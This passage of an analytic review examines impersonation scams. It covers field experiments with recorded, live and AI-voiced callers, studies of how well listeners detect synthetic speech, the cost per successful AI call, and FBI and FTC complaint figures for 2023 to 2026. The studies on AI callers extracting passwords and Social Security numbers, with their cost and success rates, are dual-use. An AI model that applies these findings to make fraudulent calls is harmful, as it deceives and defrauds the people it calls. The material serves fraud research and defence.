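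People did not look closely at the number either. The university's phones put a 91 before the number on every outside call, and the 91 was visible in all ten versions. Three people still gave the caller ID as a reason for believing the call came from the university.

### Why people believed or doubted

After the survey question, 44 people recorded a spoken explanation. Ten of the 14 who had doubted an IRS message said that the IRS would not make a call like that. The agency had by then published many warnings about such scams. This seems to support published contact rules, which state what an agency will never ask for by phone or message, but the evidence is limited because people reached the survey only after entering a digit. All ten had therefore pressed 1 and then at least one more key. Some were probably playing along, and others may have remembered the warning only when the researcher's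 voice told them about the experiment. People who recognised the scam and hung up at once would be the best evidence that the warnings worked, but they never reached the survey.

No one who had believed an IRS message gave a usable reason. Those who had believed the employer mostly mentioned the pay or the bonus. Others said that the message sounded legitimate, that they trusted their work phone, or that the caller wanted only the last four digits. A modest request can reassure people, but it made two others suspicious because they thought a real payroll office would have asked for the whole number. Tu and colleagues suspect that those two might have given the whole number if asked.

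Among the people who doubted the employer's call, six said the university would not make such a call and three noticed the number was not the university's. One person mentioned the synthetic voice. Two people who had heard the IRS message in an Indian accent gave the accent as a reason for doubt.

### Two rates of about 5%

Close to 5% of the people in Chicago and 4.9% of those in Arizona gave, or appeared to give, the last four digits of a Social Security number. The similarity between these rates is a coincidence. In Chicago, perhaps 30 of the 203 people who spoke to a live agent said the digits aloud. In Arizona, 148 people pressed keys in response to a recording, some of them at random, and the number who listened to it is unknown. The Chicago participants were mostly in their eighties and had received a letter first, while the Arizona staff were at work and had received nothing beforehand.

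The Chicago conversion rate of 16.4% is also close only by coincidence to the 16.5% that *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports for AI callers. The 16.5% is the share of people who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would comply, so it describes an intention.

Neither team measured payments, which are what most fraudsters want. People may give a caller four digits but would never send that caller their savings, so the rates cannot be used to estimate losses. The Arizona message was short, and the Chicago agent avoided the high-pressure tactics that fraudsters use, so neither experiment shows how people respond to hours of threats, as in the Mount Washington call. Both also predate current voice software, and listeners in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues often mistook that software's output for human speech.

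The experiments also had no comparison group called by a real agency, so it is unclear whether the 97 sceptics in Chicago were good at spotting a fake or doubted everyone. The 441 people who never engaged are hard to interpret too. Some must have been out and others may never answer unfamiliar numbers, so a real Social Security official who rang twice from an unfamiliar number would also have missed many of them.

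### Later field experiments

*Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls* (Hashmi, George and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan in which live callers posed as university staff. The callers told students the university had lost their fee records, demanded their father's name at once and warned that refusing might wipe out their courses. Of 100 students called, 50 answered. Twenty-six gave the name, and 18 of those also called back a number the caller supplied.

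All 100 had attended training on scam calls eight days earlier. About half had practised recognising appeals to authority, and the rest had heard a general lecture. Ten of the 21 who answered from the first group complied, compared with 16 of 29 from the second, but the sample was too small for this difference to be meaningful. Without an untrained group, the researchers could not tell whether either kind of training had helped. A father's name is also much less sensitive than part of a Social Security number, and the students had already given it when they registered for the study. Still, 52% of those who answered complied, a high rate for people who had listened to a recording of a false official the week before.

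Apart from the small test of cloned voices in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, recent field experiments have mostly used email, which costs little to send and lets researchers test the same person many times. In one, summarised in UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* (2025), researchers sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months and found that ordinary workplace training did little to stop them falling for the emails. This agrees with the Lahore result, although an employee can reread an email and has no impatient caller to answer.

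Researchers studying actual losses have had to follow real victims. In *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the addresses of older people who had already paid mail fraudsters to receive a letter, the same letter and five further mailings, or nothing. The letter came from the US Postal Inspection Service, the postal system's police force, and told recipients that they had paid a scam and how to spot others. The mailings reduced repeat victimisation. Like the letter the Chicago researchers sent, this was an unexpected official letter about money. Its recipients had particular reason to distrust it, yet enough of them evidently took it seriously for the campaign to work.

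### Consent and debriefing

Researchers cannot ask people to agree to a surprise call without warning them about it. The teams handled this differently, and each left some people worse informed than they should have been.

Tu and colleagues did not obtain consent from the staff they called. The university's ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers gave the computer help desk their phone numbers and contact list so that it could reassure anyone who reported a call. They called each person only once. The university's personnel department objected strongly to the use of its name, so the researchers attributed the messages to an invented "W-2 administration office".

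The journalism school noticed the calls within three hours and later warned its staff by email, but it did not contact the help desk. Complaints to the ethics board halted the study for about 12 hours, until the board decided that the experiment's benefits outweighed the harm. Anyone who entered a digit immediately heard a researcher explain the experiment. The call disconnected for those who pressed nothing, so a person who froze after hearing a threat of a tax lawsuit did not hear the explanation.

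In Chicago, all participants had given written consent to the health study. With their ethics board's approval, Yu and colleagues did not seek separate consent for the impersonation. They planned to debrief the participants afterwards and offer a talk on fraud, but the pandemic disrupted this, and the debriefing was still under way when the paper appeared in September 2023, almost two years after the calls. Some participants may have believed throughout that time that someone had tampered with their pension file. Fifteen people in the conversion group had dementia, and a late explanation may have meant little to them.

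The Lahore team recruited students for a vaguely described "phone usage study", paid them 500 rupees and explained the deception as soon as the test call ended. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in Florida, where volunteers agreed to take part in research on how well people "understand themselves and others" and did not know it would include simulated phishing emails. These volunteers had at least agreed to take part in a study. But people who sign up for research may be more cooperative than those who do not, and in Lahore only 100 of the 244 students who registered attended the training.

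## Experiments with AI callers

The Chicago team used a live caller, and the Arizona team used recordings from 2017. Since then, researchers have tested software that speaks far more naturally, and one team has tested software that also listens and replies. Measuring the effect of a synthetic voice on a fraudulent request requires keeping the words the same and changing only the voice. Few experiments do this, and the largest of these relied on people's predictions of their own behavior.

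### Five stories and six voice systems

Heiding and colleagues recruited a sample of 4,100 people meant to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each person to one of 37 conditions. The conditions differed in the caller's story, the voice, and whether the participant heard a recording or read a transcript. The voices came from human callers and six AI systems: ElevenLabs, Gemini, Llama Full Duplex, OpenAI's voice mode, Play.AI and Sesame. Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, which makes Llama.

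One story concerned a MasterCard account, another a Gmail account, and a third a request for a donation. The fourth involved the police and a grandmother, and the fifth a sister in distress. Each participant judged one call on five-point scales and said whether they would comply. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as compliance, so their overall figure of 16.5% includes participants who were unsure.

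People may comply more or less than they say they would. Someone who answers "unsure" in a survey may well hang up on a real caller, while nearly all of Hofling's nurses set out to obey an order that most other nurses said they would refuse.

| Story | Odds of "yes" or "unsure" relative to the MasterCard call | Share answering "yes" or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard account | 1 | About 10% (implied by the other figures) |
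| Gmail account | No significant difference | Similar |
| Donation | About 3 | 32.6% with a human voice |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | 24.1% with a human voice |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1% with a cloned voice |

The middle column compares odds, which exaggerate differences between the shares of people who would or might have complied. For the sister's call, the share was 36.1%, or odds of 0.565 (36.1 ÷ 63.9). Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the MasterCard call, or a share of 9.6%. The odds for the police-and-grandmother call were 3.1 times those for the MasterCard call, which gives a share of about 25%, roughly two and a half times as high.

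That call comes closest of the five to authority impersonation, but its 24.1% came from a human voice, so it measures how persuasive the story was, not the effect of AI. The 36.1% is also weaker evidence about cloning than it looks. Participants judged ready-made recordings, so the voice was almost certainly not their own sister's. They could respond to her distress and to the idea of a sister, but they had no familiar voice to recognise.

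### The same words in different voices

The MasterCard, Gmail and donation stories allow a fairer comparison because the same five AI systems voiced all three, and each also had a human version. The best systems, especially Sesame, received ratings close to those of the human callers and sometimes slightly higher. In the donation story, however, 32.6% of people complied with the human caller, compared with about 24% across all versions. The 24% is an estimate based on the odds of compliance, which were three times those for the MasterCard call.

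If participants were split equally, each condition had about 110 people, too few to reliably detect a real difference between 10% and 15%. The ratings therefore show that the best AI voices are not much worse than human ones, but not that the two are equally effective.

The cloned sister differed from the MasterCard caller in story, relationship to the listener, emotion and voice, so the gap between 36.1% and about 10% cannot measure the effect of cloning alone. A human stranger asking for a donation did almost as well as the clone, which suggests that the story accounts for most of the gap.

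The team also played neutral recordings that contained no scam. Sesame was the only standard AI voice that listeners rated as human-like as a real person, and a clone made with ElevenLabs matched it. Ratings for persuasiveness, trustworthiness, the caller's apparent sentiment and human-likeness were lower when the call was a scam, for transcripts as well as voices. People evidently judge whether a caller is human partly by what the caller wants.

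Listeners' ratings of a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than their ratings of its human-likeness did, whether or not they thought the caller was AI. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the message and its delivery matter more than a perfect voice. The scenario results support this conclusion, but the persuasiveness ratings are weaker evidence. Each listener rated persuasiveness and answered the compliance question about the same call within minutes, and someone inclined to comply will naturally call the caller persuasive. All four ratings also rose and fell together, so their effects are hard to separate.

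Several of the 12 people the team interviewed said that something in the sound of the AI callers made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing. In Arizona, the recorded human voice also did slightly better than the synthetic one, though chance could explain the difference.

### Software that holds a conversation

*Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested AI callers that, unlike recordings, could answer questions and respond to refusals. The study used live telephone calls with 240 English-speaking volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and had a page of its public and confidential details. Three AI callers then rang in random order. Two were harmless, a courier and a firm interested in a partnership. The third tried to obtain the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's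 Social Security number, while posing as the head of a partner company, the IT department or the personnel department.

The volunteers were paid to play a professional and helpful employee. The researchers read the transcripts and counted a success whenever the volunteer gave away the confidential detail, which 124 of the 240 (52%) did. The details were fictitious, so the volunteers lost nothing by revealing them. People guarding their own Social Security number would presumably take more care. None of the callers claimed to be a public official, though the IT and personnel departments have authority over an employee, as the payroll office did in Arizona.

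The team also tested a human caller, a professional whom companies hire to find security weaknesses through such calls. The professional asked 20 other volunteers for their Social Security number after the strongest warning. Ten gave it, compared with eight of the 20 who heard the AI caller under the same conditions. Figueiredo and colleagues report no significant difference and suggest that the software performs comparably to a professional. But with groups of 20, the results are consistent with the professional doing anywhere from 20 percentage points worse than the software to 40 points better. The professional also spoke freely, so the wording differed as well as the voice.

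In a questionnaire afterwards, 56% of the volunteers said they had suspected an AI from the start and another 26% after a few exchanges. If those answers are accurate, at least 81 of the 240 volunteers both suspected early on that the caller was software and gave it the confidential detail, because those who suspected and those who complied add up to more than the whole sample. Hindsight probably inflated the share who reported suspicion, since the researchers asked only after revealing that the callers were AI. But the overlap is plausible even if the answers are accurate. Companies use automated callers for ordinary business, so a person can recognise a synthetic voice and still think the request is genuine.

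The software also had faults that newer systems have reduced. In a quarter of the calls, it took more than about two seconds on average to reply, and 21% of volunteers said slow responses gave it away. It talked over people who were spelling out a password, and several times it read out an unfilled blank instead of the chief executive's name. Volunteers who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose information, so better software would probably succeed more often, although the correlation was weak.

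### What warnings changed

Figueiredo and colleagues gave four successive groups of 60 volunteers increasingly explicit instructions. Each cell below shows how many of 20 volunteers gave the detail away.

| Instructions before the calls | Chief executive's number | Social Security number | Password | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
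| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
| The same, with a video saying that fraudsters had targeted the company by phone | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

A general instruction to guard sensitive information protected passwords and Social Security numbers but barely reduced disclosure of the chief executive's phone number. Most people know that passwords are secret, but secretaries routinely give out phone numbers. Disclosure of the number fell by more than half once the instructions named direct phone numbers as an example of sensitive information. The video warning that the company was under attack helped less, with only three fewer volunteers complying after they saw it.

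The researchers ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning volunteers to them at random, so some of the difference could come from who signed up, though a fall from 77% to 33% is probably too large to be explained that way. A more serious problem is that volunteers received the warning minutes before the call, in the instructions for a paid task. People would have to remember a public warning for weeks or months before a call came, and half of the students who answered the Lahore team's calls complied eight days after their training.

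Of the 116 volunteers who kept the detail to themselves, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email to the company's general address. Three gave false information, and technical faults spoiled four calls. Putting a caller off has an advantage over refusing, because it moves the request, without accusing anyone of fraud, to a channel the caller may not control. It worked easily in this experiment because the AI callers soon stopped pressing and hung up, whereas a fraudster with a frightened person on the line would keep pressing.

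The warnings also affected the harmless calls. In the later groups, some volunteers refused to give the prospective partner financial details that the company had made public, or referred the caller to a colleague. An employer may accept this to protect its passwords, but a police force has more to lose if people respond to its calls in the same way.

### Whether listeners can tell an AI voice

Heiding and colleagues also asked participants whether the caller was an AI or a person. Participants correctly identified the AI voices 70.3% of the time, but recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. If everyone chose one answer or the other, they mistook between 54% and 76% of human callers for AI. The 70.3% score may therefore overstate how well they could tell the two apart, because a listener who says "AI" about most callers will be right about most AI callers without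 hearing any difference.

That interpretation depends on whether participants could answer "unsure" when asked about the voice, as they could when asked about compliance. If they could, they were undecided about some of the human voices they failed to recognise, rather than convinced that they were hearing software.

In an experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, 22 listeners classified 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers call this worse than chance, which they put at 50%. But listeners could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers marked wrong, so someone picking at random from the three answers would be right a third of the time. The sounder finding is that listeners labeled human clips "AI" about as often as they did synthetic ones.

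In that experiment, AI and human voices read the same four scripts in both calm and urgent tones, so the wording cannot explain why listeners confused AI and human voices. But there were only two AI voices and two human speakers, and other voices might have given a different result. Listeners tended to take one AI voice for a person in every clip, and the other only when it sounded urgent. They mostly took one human speaker for a machine.

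In one script, a caller from a "tax office" demanded a bank account number and PIN within the hour. More listeners judged the caller human than AI in both human recordings. The same was true of the urgent AI recording, which 59% took for a person. Only the calm AI recording had more listeners choosing "AI", at 45.5%. These are the only clips in which the speaker claimed to represent a public body, and they show that an urgent manner can make a synthetic official sound more human.

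Listeners said they took pauses, fillers such as "um", breathing and emotion as signs of a person, but Bhatti and colleagues had written the same fillers into every script, whether a person or an AI read it. Some listeners thought a voice was too smooth to be real, and one decided that a clip must be AI because banks use automated callers. The nine listeners who had attended security training got 6.4 of the 16 clips right on average, compared with 6 for the whole group. In the larger experiment, people who often used AI were no better at recognising it than those who never used it.

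*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, a much larger listening study published in 2026 by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on speech from 138 synthesis systems and compared them with a similar test from 2021. Listeners recognised fakes about as well as before but were much worse at recognising genuine speech. The table sets these results beside two others. Its last column divides the second column by the third, so a value of 1 means that a listener's verdict of "AI" gives no evidence that the speech is fake.

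| Listening test | AI voices taken for AI | Human voices taken for AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2021 baseline | 72.9% | 27.3% | 2.7 |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 2.0 |
| Lavan and colleagues, cloned voices | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |
| Heiding and colleagues, scam calls | 70.3% | 54.2–75.7% | 0.9–1.3 |

The Fraunhofer researchers describe the change as a shift towards scepticism and say that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. But if listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as doubting more real voices. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the 2021 listeners would have caught about 80% of fakes had they been as suspicious as the 2026 listeners, who caught 71%. This suggests that people have become both more suspicious and less able to tell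 real voices from fakes, which fits the improvement in the software. Speech from commercial services was among the hardest to detect, at 61.3%.

Suspicion also varies between groups. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* tested 54 native speakers of Spanish and Japanese, who were right 59% of the time and did better in their own language. They leaned towards calling a voice natural, whereas the American participants who heard scam calls leaned the other way. Listeners' suspicion can change with the content of a recording, the country or the year, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how an ordinary person will judge a phone call.

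Instruction and labelling have done little to help people recognise synthetic speech. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 529 listeners in a University College London study recognised fake speech 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand improved their accuracy by less than four percentage points. Barrington and colleagues point out that the study used only one speaker in each language, English and Chinese, and clips of 2 to 11 seconds, so the result may not hold for other voices or longer calls. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, and neither instructions nor labels about a recording's origin made a clear difference. Yet they rated synthetic recordings differently on qualities such as clarity and expressiveness,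 so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

A person receiving a call needs to know whether the caller has the authority they claim. The sound of the voice is weak evidence of this, even for someone who can always tell a synthetic voice from a human one, because human fraudsters still make calls and genuine organisations use synthetic voices for reminders and alerts.

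### What an AI call costs

Heiding and colleagues expected AI calling to make money with Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs and to lose it with the other three systems. They put the development cost at 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, and estimated that a fraudster running a single line would need 226 to 655 days to recover it. Software can run many calls at once, however. With 100 lines and the same profit per hour, recovery would take two to seven days, if there were enough people to call. The profit itself is less certain, because it depends on how many people would actually pay, and the experiment only asked them what they would do.

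Figueiredo and colleagues calculated the cost of the calls from their own bills. A call seeking confidential information lasted 109 seconds on average and cost $0.39, of which 72% went on generating the voice. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per success of $0.50 with volunteers who had no warning and $1.16 with those who had the strongest one. These figures assume that the target answers and cooperates, which real targets often won't. But even if a fraudster paid for a full call to every number and succeeded at the Arizona rate of 4.9%, each success would cost less than $8. Warnings protect the people who heed them, but an extra 66 cents per success would not make the calls unprofitable for a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

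Automating calls saves less money where human callers earn less than American wages, but it may still save some. In an online comment, Heiding noted that the team's earlier work on phishing emails had found AI cheaper than fraudsters even in lower-income countries. The saving may be smaller for voice phishing, because a call occupies a line for as long as the victim talks, while an email takes no one's time once it is sent.

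### A cloned official against a generic one

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* tested real phone calls in the cloned voice of a relative or friend and found them highly persuasive. The seven people who received the calls and those who lent their voices thought the scam would work best in a family emergency, and they saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed in advance. But nobody received the same request in a stranger's voice or a generic synthetic one. The calls combined a familiar number, a story and a cloned voice, so seven of them could not show how much each element contributed.

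The closest evidence on cloned and generic AI voices covers only how listeners perceive them. In the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62%, as the technology site Notebookcheck reports. They recognized most of the generic AI voices as artificial, according to the website VoxRater. Clones are therefore harder to detect than generic AI voices, but the recordings contained no requests for listeners to comply with.

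None of these experiments has compared a clone of a real official's voice with a generic synthetic voice, using the same script and caller ID, on people who believed they personally had something at stake. To detect a rise in compliance from 15% to 20%, such an experiment would need about 900 people in each group to listen to the call. About a third of the people the Chicago team tried to reach spoke to its agent, so at that rate researchers would have to contact about 5,700 people across both groups.

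Researchers would also need an official whose voice the recipients already knew, such as a mayor or a sheriff, and who would agree to its use in a deception. To someone who has never heard a particular police officer speak, a clone of that officer's voice is just another unfamiliar voice, so the comparison would find no difference.

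## What American complaint figures show, 2023 to 2026

The researchers who posed as officials did not take anyone's money. The largest public record of what people actually pay comes from complaints that Americans make to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. These complaints describe how people responded to real fraudsters, rather than how they acted in a role-play or said they would act. However, they include only what people choose to report.

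### From a telephone call to a statistic

In March 2026 someone claiming to be a sergeant with the local sheriff's office called a 55-year-old woman at her business. The caller said she had missed a jury trial and that there were two warrants for her arrest. She withdrew money from her bank and paid it into a bitcoin machine before realising it was a scam, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026).

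The woman's report to the police does not by itself add her loss to the FBI's national figures. She also has to file a complaint on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), as police often direct victims to do. IC3 analysts may then assign the complaint a crime type and adjust the loss. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), each complaint has only one type, and some people file more than once. Staff remove duplicate losses as far as they can.

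The centre mainly helps investigators by grouping related complaints and referring them to police forces. In December 2025, for example, Indian investigators working with the FBI arrested six people over a call centre whose staff had posed as American agencies such as the Social Security Administration. Victims had reported more than $48.7 million in losses, which encouraged the Indian investigators to pursue the case.

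Assigning each complaint a single type is difficult because many frauds fit several. The FBI defines government impersonation as posing as a government official to collect or extort money, which leaves out impostors who want only information or access. A fake officer's threat of prosecution also fits its definition of extortion. PaymentsJournal describes criminals who send a false alert about a victim's account, then transfer the victim to a supposed FBI agent or FTC official. The FBI therefore also combines fake technical support and government impersonation as call-centre fraud, which came to more than 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in 2025.

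About a quarter of all complaints have no crime type in the FBI's published tables. That share was almost the same in 2024 and 2025, so the sharp rise in government impersonation complaints between those years did not come from analysts classifying a larger share of complaints, though they may have moved some from one type to another.

The FTC keeps a separate database, the Consumer Sentinel Network, of reports that people make to it directly and reports that police forces, companies and consumer organisations pass on. The FTC explains in its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) that it does not verify the reports, and that many come from people who lost nothing and want to warn others. It excludes individual losses of $1 million or more from its totals and revises its counts as late reports arrive.

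The FBI collects complaints about internet crime, while the FTC covers consumer fraud more broadly. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) notes that their data overlap, so adding the two totals would count some victims twice.

### More complaints, similar losses

The FBI's figures for government impersonation run from 2023 to July 2026. In *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), a public notice of 17 September, the FBI counted nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. The last row of the table subtracts the 2025 figures from these totals to give the first seven months of 2026.

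| Period | Complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,190 | $394 million | $27,800 |
| 2024 | 17,367 | $406 million | $23,400 |
| 2025 | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| January to July 2026 | about 28,600 | about $800 million | about $28,100 |

Losses nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the number of complaints rose by 87%. The loss per complaint rose by 5%. If it had stayed at its 2024 level, total losses in 2025 would have been $757 million, $41 million below the actual figure. Complaints to IC3 about all kinds of crime rose by only 17% that year, so a general increase in complaining explains a small part of the growth.

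In 2026, complaints arrived at about 4,100 a month, up from 2,700 in 2025, and monthly losses rose from $66 million to about $115 million. The loss per complaint rose about 14%, which accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth in losses. These figures are approximate because the FBI rounded its totals and may have included a slightly different set of complaints in the notice.

Complaint totals can rise because impostors make more calls, because more of their calls succeed, or because more victims come forward, and the totals alone don't show which. The average loss per complaint barely changed in 2025, which fits an increase in calls better than an increase in persuasiveness. If impostors had become much more convincing, a larger share of the people who complained would have lost money, and the average would have risen unless each victim lost less.

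This evidence is weak because the average loss per complaint depends on both how many people paid and how much each of them paid. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* shows that 256,256 of 859,532 complaints about internet crime as a whole, or 30%, involved an actual loss. If the same share applied to government impersonation, the average person who paid a false official in 2024 lost about $78,000, compared with the average of $23,400 across all government impersonation complaints.

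### What the impostor threatens

In its September notice the FBI also gave figures for four versions of the fraud, covering the same 19 months.

| Pretext | Complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passport or licence needs renewing | 496 | $348,000 | $700 |
| The victim missed jury duty or a court date | 6,833 | $36 million | $5,300 |
| A medical practitioner's licence is at risk | 3,322 | $37 million | $11,100 |
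| Foreign police or diplomats are pursuing the victim | 1,809 | $140 million | $77,000 |
| All government and police impersonation | nearly 61,000 | over $1.6 billion | $26,200 |

In most of the 61,000 complaints, the caller accused the victim of a crime and threatened arrest unless the victim paid to have the charges removed or helped catch the "real" criminals.

Impersonation of foreign police produced 3% of the complaints and about 9% of the losses. Some of these impostors wore fake uniforms and used mock government offices. The FBI does not separate the complaints that involved uniforms from those that did not, so its figures cannot show whether the costumes account for the $77,000, or whether seeing an officer makes people more obedient. The victims' circumstances are another possible explanation.

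People who believe they missed jury duty expect a fine, which limits what they will pay. Scammers posing as foreign officials threaten extradition or the loss of a passport, and someone whose right to remain in the United States depends on that passport may pay whatever they can raise. These threats are also harder to check. Someone told they missed jury duty can call the local courthouse, but the FBI notes that threats involving unknown officials overseas are hard to verify.

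The people who complain may differ too. Many Americans will report a jury-duty call that they recognised as fake and ignored. A foreign student targeted by a false police officer may never have heard of IC3, and may contact the FBI only after a large loss. If fewer people who lost nothing complain about the police fraud, its average loss will be higher even if the two frauds work equally well.

Doctors presumably have more money than most students, but their average loss was $11,100, so wealth alone does not explain the gap. In 2025 the FBI received 321 government impersonation complaints from people aged 18 or 19, with an average loss of about $22,300, compared with $9,000 for people in their forties. Few teenagers have that much in savings, but an international student may be holding a year's tuition fees. A few very large losses could also explain that average.

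People aged 60 and over made 27% of the complaints in 2025 but suffered 52% of the losses, about $47,900 per complaint. FBI agent Ronald Miller told reporters that call centres use this fraud on older people because most of that generation respect law enforcement, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026).

Older people's larger losses may have more to do with their savings than with respect for officials. In the FTC's 2024 figures for all kinds of fraud, people in their seventies lost money in 24% of the cases they reported, compared with 44% for people in their twenties. When they did lose money, their median loss was $1,000, compared with $417. Older people therefore seem to pay less often but lose more when they do. They may also be more likely to report failed attempts, which would lower the share of their reports that involve a loss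 even if they were no harder to deceive.

### The share who lost money

The FTC's figures for people who posed as the government look quite different from the FBI's.

| Year | Reports | Losses | Loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 228,202 | $618 million | $2,700 |
| 2024 | 265,975 | $789 million | $3,000 |
| 2025 | about 372,000 | about $920 million | about $2,500 |

The 2025 count is the 2024 count plus the 40% increase that the FTC (2026) announced in May, and the losses come from a later FTC release. The FTC received over eleven times as many reports as the FBI received complaints, but the average loss per FTC report was a tenth of the average per FBI complaint.

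Text messages about unpaid road tolls explain part of the difference, as the FTC attributes some of its 40% increase to them. The FBI received 59,271 complaints about toll scams in 2024, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint. That is more than three times the number of government impersonation complaints it counted that year, so analysts must have placed most toll complaints under another type, probably phishing.

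The FTC also began receiving reports from more organisations. Its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) describes a new project to collect reports from courts, mostly about false officials and jury-duty scams, and lists 44 sources of toll complaints in 34 states. The FTC added 70 data sources in 2025. Some of the 40% increase therefore consists of frauds that people would previously have reported only to a court or a toll agency.

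The share of reports in which the person lost money is a better guide to compliance than the totals, because it reflects what people say they did and does not rise merely because everyone reports more. Across all fraud, the FTC (2025) found that this share rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed at about 2.6 million. On its face, the increase suggests that people became much easier to deceive.

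That conclusion does not apply to false officials. The share of all fraud reports that involve a loss depends heavily on the mix of frauds, because someone who complains about an undelivered parcel has usually paid for it. In 2024 people lost money in 76% of reports about online shopping and 79% of those about investments, but in only 22% of reports about impostors, a category that covers false officials, companies, technicians, relatives and romantic partners. In 2025 roughly four in five people who reported impostors had lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026), so the share was about 20%. These figures show no sign that compliance with impostors is rising, though the extra toll texts may have hidden a small increase by adding reports from people who did not pay.

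Even this share is far from a success rate, because people who lose money are much more likely to report a fraud than people who hang up. The relationship is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a person who reports has paid = odds that a person contacted pays × how many times likelier payers are to report

In an invented example, one in 200 people targeted by a fraud pays, and those who pay are 50 times as likely to report it as those who don't. There would then be 50 reports from people who paid for every 199 from people who didn't, so about 20% of reports would involve a loss. A fraud that fails 99.5% of the time would therefore produce the share seen for impostors.

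The same formula applies to the jump from 27% to 38%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.7. Fraudsters may have become that much more successful, or payers may have become that much more willing to report relative to people who did not pay. The Spokesman-Review reports that consumer watchdogs have seen people become more willing to admit losses in recent years. Changes in the mix of frauds could also contribute.

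Across all kinds of fraud in 2024, 19% of reports about phone calls involved a loss, compared with 11% of reports about texts, and the median loss was $1,500 for calls and $1,000 for texts. These figures are consistent with a voice being more persuasive than written words, but people may also report unwanted texts more readily, and fraudsters may save their calls for the most promising targets.

A small share of victims account for most of the money lost to impostors. Total losses rose from $2.95 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while the median loss fell from $800 to $700. The average loss in 2025, among people who lost anything, was about $17,000. Lois Greisman of the FTC told a congressional committee in March 2026 that a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more had contributed to the rise in fraud losses overall.

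Counting only lost money also misses some compliance. According to the research firm Javelin Strategy & Research, cited in PaymentsJournal, many targets who lose no money immediately still share personal information. If a real fraudster had made the Chicago calls, most of the people who gave away their details could truthfully have reported no loss to the FTC.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first published a count of AI-related complaints for 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare it with. The FBI recorded 22,364 of these complaints that year, with $893 million in losses, of which $632 million came from investment fraud. Government impersonation accounted for 260 complaints and $7.1 million in losses. Those 260 were 0.8% of all government impersonation complaints. Their average loss was $27,200, compared with $24,600 for other government impersonation complaints, but a single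 large loss could produce that difference.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI, so the figure of 260 reflects what victims noticed or suspected. A victim who didn't realize a voice was cloned would have no reason to mention AI. The Fraunhofer test also found that listeners often mistake human voices for AI, so some victims probably reported human callers as AI. The definition would also include complaints about fraudsters who promised profits from an AI trading program, whether or not they used any AI, which may have inflated the investment figure.

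The published breakdown is also incomplete, because the AI complaints it lists by crime type add up to about 13,500, leaving almost 8,900 without a type. Some of those may have involved people posing as officials.

The FBI reports that investment fraud as a whole cost victims more than $8 billion, and it takes the gap between that figure and the $632 million linked to AI as showing that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the gap doesn't show this, because it would also exist if fraudsters had used no AI in the remaining cases.

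Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) describes the rise in government impersonation as part of a broader surge that it attributes to AI voice and messaging tools. The FBI received about 15,000 more government impersonation complaints in 2025 than in 2024. For AI to account for the whole increase, about 58 complaints would have to involve AI for every one that mentioned it. Fraudsters might well use software in ways victims never see, such as writing scripts or choosing whom to call. But toll text scams spread widely without needing cloned voices, and the FBI's data do not show how much of the growth in calls from fake police officers also happened without them.

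The FBI warned in its September 2026 notice that AI lets impostors appear as officials on video calls, but it did not publish a count of such calls.

### What never reaches the agencies

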